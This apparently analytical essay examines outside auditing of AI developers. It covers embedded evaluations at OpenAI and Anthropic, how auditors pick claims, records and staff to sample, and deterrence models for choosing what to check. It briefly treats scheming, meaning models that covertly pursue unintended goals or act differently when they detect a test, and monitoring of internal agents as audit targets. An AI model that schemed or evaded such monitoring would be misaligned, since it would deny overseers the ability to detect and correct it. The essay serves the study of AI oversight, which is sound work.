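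Cost is the least supported explanation for these gaps. None of the evaluators in the table blamed a lack of money. Axios does report that benchmarks for hacking are becoming too expensive to build, and high prices surely stop some tests before anyone plans them.

The last explanation is that some tests no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest example. In cybersecurity, Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", because models that all score 95 percent may have trained on the questions. Cisco built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. A team loses nothing by dropping a test that gives every new model the same result, but it still needs a replacement, which is hard to build in the last week before a release.

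The remedy therefore depends on the case. The 20 days that AEF-1 recommends would probably have let SecureBio finish its original plan for Astra. Apollo would have learned little about Opus 4.6 from 20 more days with the same tests, because it needed different experiments as well as the time to run them.

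## How outside auditors choose what to examine

Extra time helps outside auditors only if they spend it on the right questions. A team working inside a developer has far more training runs and records than it can review, and far more employees than it can interview. It has to choose which of the developer's claims to check, how much to verify for itself, which records and people to sample, and what to leave out of its conclusion.

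### Claims, evidence and samples

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building an audit around the developer's safety claims, which the auditor tries to verify or falsify. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI come from an argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer can't safely continue building frontier models unless it can confidently make all four claims.

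An auditor who starts from a list of claims knows the work is finished once each claim has been judged supported, contradicted or unresolved. But the auditor won't examine claims left off the list. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, and thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

The easiest way for an auditor to get evidence for a claim is to ask the developer. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. An auditor can read such answers in an afternoon, but they contain only what the company chose to write.

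Comparing documents takes longer. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data to compare with the public text. Repeating the developer's tests takes the most resources. It makes most sense for claims that would overturn the conclusion if false and that the developer has a strong reason to overstate.

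Auditors also have to sample. Suppose a developer claims that its staff caught every serious incident in 20,000 sessions of agent work, and the auditors can read 300. If they pick 300 at random and find no missed incident, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 200 of the 20,000 sessions, or 1 percent, contain one. If they read the 300 most suspicious sessions, they are more likely to find a missed incident, but if they find none, they learn little about the other 19,700.

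The auditors could split the effort by examining 200 suspicious sessions and 100 random ones. If they found no incidents in the random sample, they could still have missed incidents in up to about 600 sessions, which is a weak bound. But if they found a missed incident in the random sample, they would know that their idea of "suspicious" was a poor guide.

Auditors can have AI agents read the material that people don't, but the agents are less reliable. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in August, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Teams that use agents this way should have people read a random sample of what the agents did not flag.

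Who chooses the sample also matters. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 researchers know about an undisclosed problem. If the auditors pick 15 researchers to interview at random, they have a 56 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the five, though that person would still have to speak up. If the company picks the 15 and leaves out those five, the chance is zero, but the auditors can still report that they interviewed 15 researchers.

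Finally, auditors decide what their conclusion should not cover. They can't vouch for training runs they didn't see, or for a system in October if they last saw it in July. Readers tend to remember that a company "passed an audit" and forget the exclusions, so auditors should state them next to the verdict.

### Three cases inside AI companies

METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, each sent one researcher. If both worked every weekday, they spent 32 working days in total. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

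OpenAI received the full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators limited their conclusions to the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, because OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. They stated that they had not verified OpenAI's later changes.

METR's review at Anthropic was much larger. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The staffing is less certain, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports about two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews. If that is right, METR spent nearly 140 person-days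 on the review, more than four times the maximum for the pilot.

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had seen test scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. He added that METR's review began before Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators and is separate from that promise.

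Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing even though they can't check the reasoning.

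OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover four assessors with quite different jobs. The terms below come from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, as quoted by thezvi and Mother Jones:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
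| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents, approved researchers | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
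| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR chooses its priorities within the selected run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have agreed only on the outline of a second METR assessment, which would cover monitoring. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

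Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will assess the four claims in two stages over four months. It will write one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

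Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Critics focused on who the assessors can talk to. In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces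 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that auditors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first two points are fair. But an auditor who asks for someone by name reveals that interest to the company, which may well discourage an employee with something awkward to report.

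### Why the developer's reaction matters

A company decides which records to keep and which employees to put forward, so an auditor whose checks are predictable will mostly find things in order where it looks. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, but it doesn't make those choices.

Suppose a developer could save 20 on each of two training runs by skipping safety work, and getting caught would cost it 60. The auditor has time to examine one run. If it always examines the larger, the developer will skip the work on the smaller and save 20. If the auditor tosses a coin after the work is due, skipping the work on either run saves 20 but has an expected cost of 30. The developer therefore does the work on both runs, even though only one is examined, and the audit finds nothing wrong.

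An audit can be valuable because it changed what the company did beforehand, whereas a test of a model is useful only if it can change a later decision. Counting an auditor's findings is therefore a poor way to judge its work. The auditor should announce that any run may be examined, but not reveal which one it will choose.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work out how much checking is enough. Their example is a loan applicant who falls short of a lender's requirements. The applicant can make up the difference honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6. Faking an asset statement costs 0.2 and faking income costs 0.3, but getting caught costs 2. The price of each fake is its own cost plus the chance of detection multiplied by 2:

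| Chance of detection | Fake assets | Fake income | Earn the credential | Applicant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fake assets |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Earn the credential |

Checks deter a fake when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is at least as large as the saving from faking. Fake assets save 0.4 compared with the credential, so a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. Fake income saves only 0.3, so 15 percent is enough. In this example, checking more often would cost more without deterring anyone else. It could also harm honest people, because audits sometimes wrongly accuse them.

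When people or companies differ in how much they would gain by cheating, an auditor with a limited budget has to decide whom to deter. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when the auditor divides the budget optimally, the last dollar spent on each partly checked claim deters the same value of cheating. The result assumes diminishing returns, and that someone deterred from faking one claim doesn't fake another instead.

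For instance, suppose an auditor has 20 days to spend on two kinds of claim made by several developers, and estimates how much harm each block of five days would prevent by discouraging false claims:

| | First 5 days | Next 5 | Next 5 | Last 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about monitoring of internal use | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claims about refusals | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Spending ten days on each prevents 31 units of harm, whereas a split of 15 and 5 would prevent 30 and spending all 20 days on monitoring would prevent 26. The rule resembles the one for dividing test runs among risks, but here the auditor compares the amount of cheating prevented rather than the number of faults found.

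The two rules can therefore lead to different decisions about the same claim. If a false claim saves a developer 50 and the penalty for getting caught is only 40, even certain detection won't deter the developer. Checking the claim may still be worthwhile to catch the lie, but an auditor who wants to change behaviour should spend the days elsewhere or ask for a larger penalty.

Different ways of cheating can serve the same purpose. A developer might hide a bad result by leaving the run out of its records or by relabelling it as a failed experiment. Checking for only one does not deter the developer, who can use the other. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when such methods overlap and the auditor has a fixed limit on checks, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for large cases. An auditor with a short list of claims can still work through the combinations.

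Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an auditor who commits to checking each kind of submitted report at a set rate. This auditor plans for the stable pattern of responses that would be worst for the auditor. When each audit has a price, their method finds nearly ideal rates by making all the tempting lies almost equally rewarding. They also give a similar algorithm for an auditor with a fixed budget of audits.

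Suppose developers report their own safety grades to a regulator. A low grade is worth 2 to a developer, a medium grade 6 and a high grade 10, and a developer caught overstating its grade loses 20. If the regulator checks just over 20 percent of medium reports and just over 40 percent of high ones, falsely claiming either grade is worth slightly less than 2 on average, so a low-grade developer does better by reporting honestly.

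If equal numbers of developers report medium and high grades, checking 30 percent of both takes about the same number of audits. But a false high grade would then be worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so low-grade developers would claim it. To get honest reports from the same effort, the regulator has to check high grades more often than medium ones, because falsely reporting a high grade is more profitable.

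With rates of only 5 and 25 percent, either lie would yield 5. Low-grade developers would lie, but medium-grade ones would not, because they get 6 by reporting honestly. Das and colleagues show that in their model such a threshold always separates those who lie from those who don't. They also find that, for priced audits and under their assumptions, the auditor gains no advantage by waiting to see the reports before setting the rates.

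### How far these results fit AI developers

Both models assume a penalty, which an embedded assessor can't impose. A bad finding harms the developer mainly through publicity, and a right to redact findings reduces that harm. Suppose an auditor has a 40 percent chance of detecting a false claim, but only half of such findings become public. If publicity is the whole penalty, this deters false claims only as much as a 20 percent chance of detection with every finding published, so giving up publication rights weakens deterrence as much as giving up half the checks.

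The models also apply only if the auditor can choose what to examine. Das and colleagues let the auditor set an audit rate for every kind of report, but a developer that agrees in advance on which claims, AI models and periods will be examined has set the rate for everything else at zero. METR's freedom to choose what to examine within one OpenAI training run helps a little. An agreement that covered every large run in a six-month period and let METR pick one afterwards would be a stronger deterrent without adding days of work.

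An auditor of AI systems may examine a run that contains a problem and still miss it, whereas the model of Das and colleagues assumes that an audit always exposes a false report. If the auditor examines 40 percent of runs and detects half the problems in them, the developer faces a 20 percent chance of detection. The auditor seldom knows what share of the problems it detects in the runs it examines.

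Deterrence is least suited to unintentional errors. Loan applicants know when they have invented their assets, but a developer may sincerely believe that its model doesn't scheme, and no penalty will correct a mistake the developer doesn't know about. An auditor needs ordinary testing to find such mistakes. Deterrence is better suited to matters the company controls, such as whether it ran the tests it reported, kept complete records or followed its own procedures. The November agreements leave out similar questions.

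Large AI developers are also too few for anyone to estimate from past cases how many of them a given rate of checking would deter. Auditors can use the results to avoid bad plans, such as always checking the same thing, but not to set exact rates of checking.

### What the White House accord leaves open

What an auditor examines depends partly on what rules already specify. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for that commitment. Those agreements differ widely in scope, time and access, so OpenAI evidently reads the accord as leaving all three to negotiation.

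New York City's law on hiring software fixes what the auditor has to calculate. This makes the results comparable but gives the auditor little reason to look at anything else. The EU's code is less prescriptive, naming the risks but leaving the depth of access to judgement.

A rule could combine the strengths of these approaches by fixing a short list of claims that every audit must cover, giving auditors the right to choose their own samples of records and staff, and reserving time for anything suspicious they find after arriving. The fixed list would prevent developers from negotiating awkward claims out of the audit. Without it, two companies could both report a completed audit even though one auditor examined the whole monitoring system and the other examined a single training run.

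### Deeper access and the developer's goodwill

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, and testing through an outside connection can't reveal, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model.

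Outside auditors depend on access that the company grants and can decline to renew. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's (2026) post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the evaluators tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies, though a customer or regulator might have found those comparisons the most useful part of the report. The evaluators stood by their conclusions but called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

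Companies do have reasons to restrict what auditors see and publish. CNA notes that they worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the company's faster progress would show others how to speed up too. That argument is plausible for this subject, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold a finding that a safeguard had failed, once the company had repaired the safeguard.

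Whether deeper access is worth these restrictions depends on how much reaches the public. Suppose an unrestricted outside test has a 20 percent chance of detecting some problem, and an embedded audit has a 70 percent chance. If the developer lets auditors publish half of such findings, the public learns of the problem 35 percent of the time, and the embedded audit is better for everyone. If it lets them publish one in five, the public learns of the problem only 14 percent of the time. The break-even point is publication of about 29 percent of such findings. Below that, the developer is still much better informed and may fix the problem, but outsiders have less information for judging the developer than the outside test would have given them.

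METR's work with Anthropic is some evidence that an auditor can publicly disagree with the company it audits. In its review of the Risk Report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had controlled METR's conclusions as tightly as it controlled the evidence, it would probably have preferred to leave out the point about the threshold.

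The right to disclose that material was redacted is the easiest protection for a company to grant, because it reveals none of the company's secrets. Terms have varied even within OpenAI. The report on the Hugging Face investigation, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text. The evaluators in the monitoring pilot had no right to make such a statement on their own, but Apollo will have that right.

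That right doesn't help when an auditor softens a finding to stay on good terms, because there is no redaction to disclose. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators on the Hugging Face investigation. He argued that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Access alone wouldn't remove the pressure, though, since an auditor with more access has more to lose. Publishing the next finding would be less risky for an auditor if the length of the engagement were fixed in advance and the auditor had a guaranteed right to explain publicly why it ended early.
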